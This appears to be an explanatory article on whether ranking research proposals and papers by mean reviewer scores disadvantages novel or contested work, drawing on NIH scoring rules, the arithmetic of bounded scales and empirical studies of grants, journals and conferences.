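# Does averaging expert ratings penalize novel and contested research?

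## How could taking an average work against unusual research?

In peer review, experts judge the work of other researchers in their field. Research funders use it to choose among proposals, and since the experts seldom agree, a funder needs a way to turn several opinions into one decision. Most take an average. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the funder ranks applications by the panel's mean score and funds them from the top down until the budget runs out. This is the mean rule, and the score at which funding stops is the funding line. Some funders use medians or quintiles instead (*Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking*). Scientific conferences score papers in much the same way, and companies that train AI systems on human ratings also have to combine several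 opinions into one number.

Critics say that averaging expert ratings favors work nobody objects to over novel or contested research. Novel research departs from what its field has done before, for example by combining knowledge that nobody had combined. Contested research is work to which qualified experts give widely different scores. Research can be novel without being contested, or contested without being novel, though the two are often treated as the same. Experts can all like or all dislike a new idea, and they can disagree about the statistics in a routine drug trial.

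### From reviews to a decision

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which awards more than $30 billion a year, is the world's largest funder of life sciences research. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how it scores proposals. At least three reviewers read each application, write critiques and give a preliminary score from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. Normally, the half of applications with the best average preliminary scores go on to a discussion by the whole panel of about twenty members. Everyone on the panel then votes, including members who weren't assigned to write a critique.

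Reviewers vote privately and in whole numbers. According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, staff average the votes, round to one decimal place and multiply by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes a final score of 13. Some applications also get a percentile, which NIGMS's *Success Rate, Percentile Ranks and Grant Budgets* defines as the application's rank among all scores from its review group's last three meetings.

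Many institutes then set a funding cutoff, which NIH calls a payline. Paylines seldom went beyond the 20th percentile and at some institutes were around the 10th, according to *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. The National Library of Medicine's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* puts the raw scores of the applications most likely to be funded between 10 and 30, on a scale that runs to 90.

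NIH still averages the scores, but it has changed how its institutes use them. In November 2025, it told institutes to stop relying on paylines, starting with the January 2026 round (NIH, 2025). About half of them had used one. Staff now weigh the score together with the written critiques, the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage and the geographic balance of grants, and the institute's director decides. It is hard to judge how much difference this makes. Directors could always depart from the ranking, but *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) cites a 2011 estimate that out-of-order funding happened only about five percent of the time.

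In August 2026 NIH proposed to go further. Panels would vote as before and staff would still compute the mean, but applicants, program staff and institute leaders would see only a category: "most competitive" for the top quarter, "competitive" for the next quarter, and "not discussed" for the rest. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that this would keep the scores from the people who have to interpret the reviews. Comments closed on October 13, and NIH does not appear to have announced a decision since. Meanwhile, because of a backlog, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) limits discussion at most meetings to 30 to 35 percent of applications through the January 2027 round. The middle third can still be funded without being discussed. The pure mean rule is therefore now a simplified model of NIH and no longer its stated policy, but much of the sorting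 still depends on the mean.

Comparisons read backwards when 1 is the best score, so from here on all scores are reversed, with 9 the best and 1 the worst, as Carson and colleagues coded them for their statistics. Each NIH vote is subtracted from 10, so a final NIH score of 20, which is a mean vote of 2.0, becomes a mean of 8.0.

### Mean, spread and three different claims

Suppose n reviewers give a proposal the scores x₁, x₂, … xₙ. The mean is their sum divided by their number:

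x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The variance measures how far the scores lie from that mean. Take each score's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares:

s² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²] / n

The standard deviation, s, is the square root of the variance, so it is measured in points on the original scale. It is zero when all the reviewers agree.

A wider spread of scores does not by itself lower a proposal's mean. A proposal with scores of 7, 7 and 7 ties with one scored 9, 7 and 5 when ranked by mean, although the standard deviation is zero for the first and about 1.6 for the second. Both means are 7 because the second proposal's extra two points from one reviewer offset the two points lost from another.

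Jon Lorsch, NIH's deputy director for extramural research, used nearly the same pair in a webinar that NIH (2026) held in August. He compared three reviewers who each give a 3 on NIH's scale with three who give 1, 3 and 6, and pointed out that the panel could end at a final score of 30 in both cases. The second set averages 3.3, so its scores would have to change in the later discussion for the panel to reach 30. Lorsch objected that an average loses information about the disagreement, which is true but is a different objection from saying that an average punishes disagreement.

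The usual complaint about averaging combines three claims:

1. Experts score novel work lower.
2. Experts disagree more about novel work.
3. The mean rule handles that disagreement badly.

Any of these could be true without the others, and they call for different fixes. If reviewers mark novelty down, a proposal that deserved three 8s gets three 6s, and no method of combining the scores can correct this, because the mean, the median and the highest score are all 6. If reviewers only disagree more, the proposal gets something like 9, 7 and 5, which has the same mean as 7, 7 and 7. Ranking the two equally may be correct. Calling it a mistake requires a reason to think the divisive proposal is the better bet, for instance that a few extreme successes make up much of the value of research.

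Carson and colleagues write in their abstract that more novel ideas are "less likely to gain consistently high ratings across evaluators" and so less likely to get funded. A proposal can miss "consistently high" because its scores are low or because they are inconsistent. These are easy to confuse, but only inconsistent scores involve disagreement.

### Why one critic can outweigh four supporters

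However, disagreement can hurt a proposal through the mean because the scale has limits. Suppose the highest possible score is 9 and the funding line is 8.0. A proposal that gets an 8 from each of five reviewers has a mean of 8.0 and passes. If four reviewers give it a 9 and the fifth gives it a 3, the mean is 7.8 and it fails.

If the funding line is an average of 8.0, a critic who gives a 3 is five points below it. A supporter who gives the top score of 9 is only one point above it, so four supporters make up four of the five points. With the line at L, it takes (L − c) / (9 − L) supporters giving a 9 to offset a critic who gives a score of c. For a critic who gives a 3, that is two supporters with the line at 7.0, five at 8.0 and eleven at 8.5. The closer the line is to the top, the more supporters it takes to offset one critic, and NIH's practice has been to fund close to the top.

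The same limit explains why the mean rule tends to pick proposals that reviewers agree on, as Carson and colleagues say. A high mean leaves little room for disagreement, whatever the merits of the work. On a scale from 1 to 9, the variance can't exceed (9 − x̄)(x̄ − 1), so the standard deviation can be as high as 4 for a proposal with a mean of 5, but only about 2.6 for one with a mean of 8.

Barnett and colleagues found some evidence of this in 227 applications that won funding through the American Institute of Biological Sciences between 1999 and 2006, in a competition where 11 percent succeeded. The standard deviation of a winning application's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with its worst score and 0.05 with its best. When reviewers disagreed about a winning application, it was usually because one of them had scored it poorly while the others generally liked it. Applications that only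 one reviewer rated highly were unlikely to be in the sample, because their average scores would not have been competitive.

How unfair this is depends on what the four supporters meant by a 9. If they think the proposal is exactly one point better than an 8, the mean of 7.8 accurately reflects the panel's opinion, and the critic's score fairly kept the proposal below the line. The cap distorts the result only if some supporters would have gone higher on a longer scale. An average of just 9.25 from the four would have been enough to reach the line. Nobody can tell from the score sheet whether they would have gone higher, because a very good proposal and the best one in a decade both get a 9.

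Panel size matters too. In a full NIH panel of twenty, nineteen 9s and a single 3 average 8.7, so the proposal passes easily, and it would take four such critics for it to fail. But the assigned reviewers' preliminary scores, often only three of them, normally determine which applications the panel discusses. At that stage, scores of 9, 9 and 3 average 7.0, the same as three lukewarm 7s. If the proposal does reach discussion, a lone critic may also persuade colleagues.

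### Why spread can also help

So far the scores have been fixed, but in practice they depend on who is on the panel. This creates a second effect, which often favors the divisive proposal. Suppose every qualified expert in a field had scored a proposal, and the funder then drew five of them at random. The line is still at 8.0.

| What the field's experts would give | Average across the field | Standard deviation | Chance that five random reviewers pass it |
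|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 7 | 7.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Half give 8, half give 6 | 7.0 | 1 | 3% |
| Half give 9, half give 5 | 7.0 | 2 | 19% |
| Everyone gives 8 | 8.0 | 0 | 100% |
| Nine in ten give 9, one in ten gives 3 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 59% |

The three proposals with a field average of 7.0 all belong below the line. The one that everybody rates a 7 can never get over it. Spread helps the one that splits the field between 9s and 5s, which passes whenever at least four of its five reviewers give it a 9, about one time in five. But spread hurts a proposal that belongs above the line. The last proposal in the table has a better average than the one everyone rates an 8, yet it fails 41 percent of the time because one hostile reviewer in five is enough to put it below the line. Larger panels reduce the effect of luck. With twenty independent reviewers, the proposal that splits the field passes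 only about 2 percent of the time.

Decisions at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, show a similar pattern. *What Drives Paper Acceptance? (2025)* covers the conference's reviews from 2017 to 2025. Among papers with a mean score below 5, accepted papers had more varied scores than rejected ones, while the reverse was true for papers with a mean above 6. The luck of the draw just described can't explain this, because the comparison takes the scores as given. More likely, the people making the final decisions looked beyond the mean and were swayed by a strongly positive or negative review.

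For a funder, the more relevant case is a competition in which most applicants fail. If scoring errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to a proposal's real merit, the share of proposals that passes a fixed line is Φ((μ − L)/σ). Here μ is the average merit of the proposals, L is the line, σ is the standard deviation of the scores they receive, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) uses a more general form of this formula. When the average proposal is below the line, the fraction (μ − L)/σ is negative. More noise increases σ, which moves the fraction closer to zero and raises the pass rate towards one half.

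In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) compared two groups of candidates in the same competition. The groups had the same spread of true quality, but the selector could estimate quality less precisely for one of them. Picking the highest estimates gives the harder-to-judge group more than its share of places when fewer than half of all candidates can win, and less than its share when more than half can. If novel proposals are harder to judge, the first result goes against the complaint that averaging shuts them out.

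This is a weak defense of averaging, though. The extra winners are selected because of lucky scores, and in the same model the selector would have chosen better candidates by taking an equal share from each group. Lu and Smits likewise show that for a funder with a fixed number of grants, scaling up the noise can never improve the quality of what it picks.

A modest bias against novel work can also erase this advantage. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and proposals pass if they score at least 1.5 above the average. If the error in scoring ordinary proposals has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 9 percent of them pass. If the error for novel proposals is twice as large, about 14 percent of those pass. But this assumes that reviewers are right about novel work on average. If they also mark it down by 0.4, the two pass rates are equal again, and with a larger markdown, novel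 proposals pass less often than ordinary ones.

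## Do experts give novel proposals lower scores?

Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether experts score novel work lower. Most studies of grant proposals find a penalty, at least for the most unusual work, but the largest study of journal manuscripts finds a small advantage for novel manuscripts. The results conflict partly because the researchers counted different things as novel.

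### How researchers measure novelty

Reviewers' opinions are an unreliable measure of a proposal's novelty, because a reviewer may call a proposal original just because they like it. Most researchers therefore count unusual combinations, which in medicine can be combinations of keywords. The US National Library of Medicine labels the articles in its PubMed database with terms from a fixed list of more than 26,000. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had a trained librarian label research proposals the same way. A proposal with N keywords has N(N − 1)/2 pairs of them, and its novelty is the share of those pairs that no earlier article had combined. A proposal with 12 keywords, about the average in their study, has 66 pairs, so if six are new, its novelty is 9 percent.

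The other common method uses the journals in a paper's reference list. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, compared how often papers cite two journals together with how often they would do so by chance:

z = (observed − expected) / (standard deviation of expected)

A low z means the pair is rare. Since one reference list can contain hundreds of pairs, they sorted each paper's pairs from rarest to most common and used the z a tenth of the way up to measure novelty and the z halfway up to measure conventionality. A paper can be high on both if it has a few rare pairs and the rest are common.

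*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) used a stricter version that counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. It gives a pair more weight when the two journals come from distant fields.

All of these methods work on thousands of documents without anyone reading them, but they can miss a lot. A proposal to overturn a theory may have the same keywords and references as a proposal to defend it. These methods can also make a scientist who cites haphazardly look original.

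### Blind reviews of 150 proposals

Boudreau and colleagues redesigned a grant competition at a large US medical school. The school asked for short proposals on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150, each from a single author. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty and gave each of them 15 randomly chosen proposals to score for likely impact, from 1 to 10 (best). This produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. Authors and reviewers didn't know each other's names, and the reviewers worked alone.

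More novel proposals got lower scores. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an early version of the study, reports a penalty of 4.5 percentile points of rank for each standard deviation of novelty, or about seven places out of 150. In the 2016 version, the expected score fell by 2.7 points from the least to the most novel proposal, a drop about as large as the standard deviation of all the scores.

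However, the finding that novel proposals score lower depends on statistical adjustments. Randomly assigning reviewers rules out the possibility that novel proposals went to harsher reviewers by chance, but nobody can randomly assign novelty, and novel proposals may differ from ordinary ones in other ways. The researchers therefore adjusted for the author's publications and citations, the topic, and features such as length and the number of figures. Without these adjustments, the drop was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

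Boudreau and colleagues found it reassuring that the penalty generally grew as they adjusted for more factors, since it should have shrunk if weak proposals were the real cause. That is reasonable, but an estimate that grows tenfold with adjustment depends heavily on the adjustments being right. They also had the necessary data only for authors inside the university, who submitted 72 of the proposals, so the 689 scores in this part of the analysis contain at most 72 independent observations of novelty.

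The two versions also differ on the shape of the penalty. In 2012 the researchers described it as uniform, but in 2016 they attributed it mostly to the most novel fifth of proposals and found that slightly more novelty raised scores among the least novel ones. If the later account is right, reviewers favor some novelty and penalize only high levels of it.

Reviewers with less expertise in a proposal's subject gave higher scores, and this finding is more secure because it comes directly from the random assignment. Reviewers who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. When the researchers compared the keywords of each reviewer's papers with those of the proposal, the most distant reviewers gave scores about one point higher than the closest. The researchers attribute this to specialists noticing more faults.

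Specialists seem to be harsher on all proposals, whether or not they are novel. Veugelers and colleagues describe the result as specialists being especially hard on new ideas in their own field, but when Boudreau and colleagues tested for this, they found no sign of it, although their estimate was imprecise. Specialists' harshness can still distort a ranking if some proposals go to specialists and others to reviewers from more distant fields. Ranking the 150 proposals by the score of each one's closest reviewer, instead of by its average score, would have moved them by a mean of 32 places.

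The researchers favor the explanation that novel proposals scored lower because experts misjudge ideas outside the areas they know. They concede that novel proposals might instead have worse prospects. According to the 2012 version, doubts about feasibility could account for only a minority of the penalty.

### Applicants with a record of novel work

The European Commission set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund "high risk/high gain" research. Veugelers and colleagues analyzed about 8,700 applications from 2007 to 2013, of which a little over one in ten succeeded. They did not have the proposals or the reviewers' scores, so they judged applicants' novelty by the papers they had published in the previous five years. They classed about one applicant in seven as novel, meaning that at least one of those papers was among the most novel 1 percent in its field.

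Overall, these applicants succeeded about as often as everyone else. But scientists who publish more are more likely to have at least one very unusual paper, and output was also related to success. The novel applicants did worse than others with similar output, field and country. Also adjusting for very highly cited papers made almost no difference, even though applicants with one succeeded twice as often as average. The estimate in the 2022 working paper amounts to a drop to about 7 percent for someone who would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of winning.

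The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), reports that the penalty fell especially on early-career applicants and on people outside the top host institutions. In the working paper, though, the difference between career stages was small, with the same 10 percent chance falling to just under 7 percent for early-career applicants and just over 7 percent for established ones.

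All this evidence is about the applicant's past work, not the proposal. Someone with one very unusual paper may propose something routine next, and scientists may leave their boldest ideas out of an application if they expect the funder to dislike them. The panel may also have reacted to the applicant's record without noticing its novelty. In the first round, each panel had 100 to 200 applications to review and probably relied on quick signals such as citations and the prestige of journals. Novel papers do badly on both at first. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that such papers take longer to gain recognition and tend to appear in less prestigious journals than one would expect.

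Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, responded in Science|Business that the study's novel applicants had only a "slightly lower" success rate, that many of them won grants, and that the gap didn't appear among senior applicants or those at top institutions. She also suspected that unusual references often indicate interdisciplinary research, which the ERC already knew was at a disadvantage because such proposals fall between its panels. The ERC has since dropped feasibility as a criterion in the first round of evaluation.

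If the drop is from 10 percent to 7, "slightly" understates it, because novel applicants would win nearly a third fewer grants. But Leptin makes a good point about interdisciplinary work. The measure gives extra weight to citing distant fields together, so it is bound to pick out people who work between disciplines. If that explains the gap, reviewers may not dislike new ideas at all, and the remedy is to find reviewers who know both fields.

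Other funders show a similar pattern. Veugelers and colleagues, in their review of earlier research, describe a Swiss program for breakthrough research in which scientists inclined towards novelty were more likely to apply but less likely to win funding. In a French program for new areas of research, such scientists were also more likely to apply, but no more likely to win funding.

A more recent study offers indirect evidence from the proposals themselves. Yifan Qian and colleagues examined 5,700 confidential applications to NIH and the US National Science Foundation from 2021 to 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). The more scientists had used AI to write a proposal, the more it resembled work that had already won funding. Proposals with heavier AI use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed,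 according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026). Reviewers may have favored familiar ideas, but AI may also have made those proposals clearer or more persuasive.

### Bold projects with obvious weaknesses

Reviewers can recognize a project's potential and still prefer to fund something else. *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?* (Krieger and Nanda, 2021) examines a contest in which one of the world's largest pharmaceutical companies sought "transformative, breakthrough innovation." Twelve teams pitched for four places, each worth roughly $2 million and 18 months of work. Scientists and other staff in the audience rated the projects from 1 to 5 on transformational potential, breadth, feasibility, team and time to a first prototype. The company's formula gave potential triple weight and feasibility and team double weight. At the end of a session, 61 participants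 divided a hypothetical $100 among the four projects they had just seen, with the weighted averages of their own ratings displayed.

Projects with uneven ratings received less than their averages predicted. These were usually projects with high potential but low feasibility or a long wait for a prototype. When someone gave a project a 5 for potential and a 1 for time to prototype, the gap cost it a further $9.50, or 38 percent of the $25 the average project received.

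Krieger and Nanda didn't measure novelty, and the unevenness was between one person's ratings on different criteria, so their result isn't evidence about disagreement between reviewers. But it suggests that averaging isn't always the problem. A bold, flawed project and a balanced one with the same total ranked equally under the weighted average, but the bold project did worse when people made an overall judgment of their own. NIH asks each reviewer for an overall score, so bold projects could be marked down there in the same way before anyone calculates a mean.

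The money was imaginary, however, and the company's real panel seemed less cautious. Three of the panel's four winners were among the audience's top four, but the audience ranked the fourth winner ninth by average score and third for transformational potential. Krieger and Nanda had no data on how the projects turned out, so nobody yet knows whether the audience or the panel was right.

### Finished work does better

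Teplitskiy and colleagues analyzed about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The journals accepted 32 percent of them. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, and 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. Papers that made a few unusual connections in a familiar setting therefore had the best chance of acceptance. But conventional papers did worse at *Cell*, a leading biology journal.

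Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Reviewers were roughly neutral across all the journals, although those at the physics journals somewhat favored novel papers. Editors were more likely to send novel manuscripts out for review. Then, among papers with equally favorable reviews, they accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and 18 points more often at *Cell*. If editors had ranked manuscripts only by the reviewers' average recommendation, much of the advantage for novel papers would have disappeared.

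The journal data also lend some support to Leptin's point about interdisciplinary work. Papers that cited a wider range of journals were less likely to succeed, although papers that cited rare combinations of journals were more likely to succeed.

Missing data could have made journals look more favorable to novelty than they are. Teplitskiy and colleagues generally needed a manuscript's published reference list to calculate its novelty, so they could include a rejected paper only if it was later published elsewhere and they could find it. They couldn't match 46 percent of the papers that *Cell* rejected, compared with 5 percent of those it accepted. If novel papers are more likely to go missing after a rejection, the acceptance rate among the remaining novel papers will be inflated. For 2,778 *Cell* submissions, the researchers had both the original and the published version, and novelty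 at submission also predicted acceptance. This check addresses the concern that authors changed their references during review, but it doesn't account for papers that were never published.

Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes a study of about 700,000 publications in which more novel papers also spent longer in the journals' handling process.

Grant renewals fall between proposals and finished papers, because the committee sees a plan for new work along with the results of the old. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 cycles of NIH's standard research grant, of which 45 percent led to a renewal. Grants whose publications used more new combinations of keywords were renewed more often. But on each of four measures of risk, the riskiest tenth of grants were renewed less often than the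 safest tenth. On three of these measures, the differences were 9.5 percentage points for the gap between a grant's most and least cited papers, 6.9 points for how far scientists moved from their own earlier work, and 4.0 points for how much they worked on things that other grantees in their area did not.

Azoulay and Greenblatt couldn't see applications that failed to win a first grant, so their data may leave out the ideas reviewers liked least. They also couldn't tell scientists whose renewal applications failed from those who never applied for renewal.

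### Why the results differ

The stage at which research is reviewed probably explains much of this pattern. A reviewer of a proposal has to guess whether the idea will work, while a reviewer of a manuscript can look at the results. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which this difference produces the whole pattern without any bias against novelty. In the model, research is valuable when it changes people's minds, which it can do only if they doubted the idea beforehand. Suppose reviewers think an unusual hypothesis has a one-in-five chance of being true. They would expect a proposal to test it to fail, but they would value a paper with strong evidence for it because it would change their minds.

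Differences in measurement matter too, but they can't easily explain the contrast between the ERC and the journals. When Veugelers and colleagues switched to a measure of rare journal pairs much like the one Teplitskiy and colleagues used, the penalty at the ERC shrank but didn't disappear.

Differences in how the two keyword studies measured novelty may explain more of the contrast between their results. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs of keywords that had never appeared together. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that had first appeared within the previous three years, so a grant in a new area could look novel even if many other laboratories had moved there too. Their measure of working apart from other grantees is closer to what people usually mean by an unconventional idea, and grants for such work had lower renewal rates.

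The hardest problem is comparing novel work with ordinary work of the same quality. At both the medical school and the ERC, the raw gap was small, and a clear penalty emerged only after the researchers adjusted for other differences. At the ERC, the adjustment for the number of papers was probably the one that mattered, since adjusting for citations barely changed the penalty. Adjusting for the number of papers is easy to defend, because people who publish more have more chances to write one very unusual paper. The medical school's result is less secure, because the size of the penalty depended so much on which adjustments the researchers made.

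The journal study by Teplitskiy and colleagues has a different problem because it used reviewers' recommendations as its main measure of quality. If reviewers undervalued novel papers, editors who merely corrected for this would appear to favor novelty.

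## Do novel ideas divide experts more than ordinary ones?

People disagree more about novel ideas than about ordinary ones when they judge business pitches or films. It is less clear that scientists do so when they review research, and the two most direct tests found no difference. The evidence is stronger that people think less of an idea once they know others disagree about it.

### Business pitches, films and sandwiches

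*Greater Variability in Judgements of the Value of Novel Ideas* (2024), by business researchers Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot, is the best-known evidence that novelty divides people. Its five studies covered business pitches, films, abstract art, sandwiches and investment decisions, according to *Why We Reject New Ideas* (Nautilus, 2024).

Johnson and Proudfoot collected 1,088 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television show on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money, according to the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas*. According to Misirlisoy's *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial*, 1,927 people recruited online rated the pitches from 1 to 7 for how unusual or unfamiliar they were. Another 1,000 people then rated the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel pitches, and their ratings varied 7.28 percent more for the novel ones. If that figure refers to the standard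 deviation, it is the difference between 1.50 and 1.61 points.

Johnson and Proudfoot used 523 audience evaluations of films from the Sundance Film Festival between 2015 and 2022. They measured novelty by the festival's own categories, treating sections such as NEXT and Midnight as more novel than the sections for US narrative films and world documentaries. Ratings varied more in the novel sections. However, a film in the Midnight section might also divide an audience because of its genre or subject.

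In another study, hospitality workers judged how well 40 sandwiches would sell, and they disagreed more about the unusual ones. The researchers then asked some workers to imagine a restaurant that sold only sandwiches nobody had tried before, and these workers disagreed more about the conventional sandwiches.

The reversal fits Johnson's explanation that people judge an idea by comparing it with something they know. They mostly compare a familiar idea with the same things, but each person may compare a new one with something different. When Johnson was in Afghanistan with the US Army, for example, he proposed that soldiers leave their armored vehicles and look for buried bombs on foot. Some colleagues called the idea brilliant, while others told him he wouldn't survive two weeks. Johnson thinks the critics were judging it by their experience in Iraq, where the bombs were different and the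 Army's detection equipment worked better.

Johnson told Swift, in *We already knew there's a bias against creativity*, that the average effect across the studies was 0.63 standard deviations. At that size, about three quarters of highly novel ideas would divide people more than the average conventional idea does. This sounds much larger than the 7.28 percent figure because it reflects how consistently novel ideas are more divisive, not how much more divisive they are.

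He also said that people rated novel ideas as slightly less useful on average. He thought this made the result more striking, because spread usually grows with the size of the numbers, so lower ratings should vary less. But as with funding scores, ratings have less room to vary when the average is close to the top of the scale. If most ideas scored above the midpoint, the lower average for novel ideas could explain some of their extra spread.

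Most of the raters were people recruited online, hospitality workers or festival audiences, rather than scientific experts, although the University of Utah says the festival audiences included film critics and industry insiders. Scientists who review proposals in their own field have had similar training and know much of the same earlier work, so they may have common points of comparison that the public lacks, and that a panel drawn from several fields may lack too.

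### Do reviewers of research show the same pattern?

The medical school competition run by Boudreau and colleagues is a good test because about 14 people scored each proposal without knowing what the others thought. The scores of the most novel fifth of proposals were no more spread out than those of the rest. The researchers also fitted a model in which the spread could change with novelty. They estimated that scores were about 19 percent less spread out for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, with a margin of error running from a decrease of about 50 percent to an increase of about 12 percent. This range rules out a large increase in disagreement, but not one as small as the increase for the *Shark Tank* pitches.

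Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that reviewers at 49 journals didn't disagree more about manuscripts that were more novel, according to Jared Wadley of Michigan News. Wang (2026) cites this result in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* as a reason not to treat disagreement as a sign of novelty.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*. They estimated how surprising a paper's abstract was from its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They used only papers that came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the abstracts. Among 8,005 conference papers, those with more surprising abstracts tended to have a wider gap between their highest and lowest reviewer scores. Their reviewers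 also used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often.

However, the wider gap was statistically significant with only two of the four language models. The standard deviation of the scores also gave a significant result with two models, but not the same two. The models ranked papers almost identically by how surprising they were, so the effect is probably small. Perplexity also isn't a pure measure of novelty. Retracted articles had an average perplexity of 12.1, close to the 13.2 for papers a panel of scientists had named as surprising, while ordinary research articles averaged 9.2.

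Novel research could also divide reviewers indirectly, by being risky. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, had scientists score made-up reviews of grant proposals, and varied the risks and weaknesses that the reviews described. The 605 experienced reviewers' scores were more spread out when the review described a riskier project, according to Wang. Because the researchers set the level of risk, this is stronger evidence that risk causes disagreement than a comparison of real proposals would be. But novel projects aren't always risky, and the participants were reacting to a short description of a project's strengths and weaknesses, not to a new idea.

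### Disagreement about what is new

Experts can also disagree about whether an idea is novel. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) examines 98 research ideas that several experts had rated for novelty from 1 to 10. Two experts rating the same idea differed by 1.8 points on average. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Reviewers disagree partly because they know different things. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) describes a protein design paper that used techniques for recombining proteins. Reviewers who knew the field's history recognized the techniques from earlier work, while others thought they were new. Reviewers may also focus on different parts of a paper, so that one praises a new application and another complains that the method is old.

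In *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, Yang and Zhang (2026) compared what authors and reviewers wrote about the novelty of 15,328 papers that *Nature Communications* published between 2016 and 2021. In 87 percent of the papers, the authors promoted their results as new, but at least one reviewer praised the novelty of the results in only about half of those.

The reviews contained no scores, so Yang and Zhang calculated some from the text. They gave a sentence about novelty 2 points if it included a positive word, −1 if it included a negative word and 1 otherwise. A reviewer's score was the average of these points, or 0 if they wrote nothing about novelty. Yang and Zhang measured disagreement about a paper as the variance of its reviewers' scores.

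Yang and Zhang then ranked the papers by novelty, based on rare combinations of journals in their reference lists, and divided them into groups of 5 percent each. Among moderately novel papers, reviewers disagreed more about those with more promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary." The relationship was weak among the most and least novel papers. Yang and Zhang suggest that promotional language sways reviewers mainly when it is unclear how new the work is.

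This is evidence about promotional language, since Yang and Zhang don't report whether the most novel papers divided reviewers more than the least novel ones. Their measure also counts silence as disagreement. If one reviewer praises a paper's novelty (scored 2), another mentions it neutrally (1) and a third doesn't mention it (0), the variance is 0.67, although none of them disagree. If two reviewers mention the novelty neutrally and the third says it is lacking, the variance is only a little higher, at 0.89. The study also covers only published papers, so it leaves out any that reviewers rejected for lack of novelty.

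### Do people hold disagreement against an idea?

In the last of their studies, Johnson and Proudfoot asked 401 investors whether they would invest in a product. Each investor first saw a graph of how a group of experts and colleagues had supposedly rated it. The average rating was the same in every graph, but some graphs showed close agreement and others wide disagreement. According to Misirlisoy, investors were 18 percent more likely to invest when the ratings agreed, and they took disagreement as a sign of risk.

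Averaging would have rated these products equally, so it can't be what hurt the divisive one. The investors penalized disagreement because they could see it. If funders do the same, giving them more discretion over the ranking could make things worse for contested research. But Wang notes that program directors at ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research, tend to favor proposals that divided the reviewers.

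As described earlier, *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* found that papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) with more varied scores were rejected more often if their mean score was high or borderline (5 to 6), and accepted more often if it was low. All these relationships were weak. The table shows how one extra point of variance, which is the difference between scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6, 6, 8, 8, would change the chance of acceptance.

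| Mean score | Share accepted | Change in the odds of acceptance per extra point of variance | New chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 7% | +23% | about 8.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 39% | −3.5% | about 38% |
| Above 6 | 93% | −21% | about 91% |

The share accepted covers papers whose authors replied to the reviews, a slightly different set from the one used to calculate the odds. Extreme disagreement seems to matter more. Among high-scoring papers, the acceptance rate was about 28 percentage points lower for those near the top 1 percent in score variance.

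In *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, Sun and Kejriwal looked more closely at the 1,419 submissions to ICLR 2019 and selected 775 papers whose scores were all between 4 and 7. ICLR accepted 246 of them. The average standard deviation of the scores was 0.80 for rejected papers and 0.59 for accepted ones. This isn't independent confirmation, because *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* also covers 2019.

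These are correlations, and neither compares papers with exactly the same mean. A committee that looked only at the mean could have produced much of the pattern. Among papers with means below 5, those closest to 5 have the best chance of acceptance, and they also have more room for disagreement than papers that nearly everyone rated a 1. Among papers with means above 6, those closest to 10 have the best chance but the least room for disagreement. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) shows how much a proposal's average position can affect the spread. Reviewers each ranked ten proposals for time on a radio observatory, and the typical spread of ranks was about 2.8 for proposals in the middle, 2.1 for the best and 1.9 for the worst.

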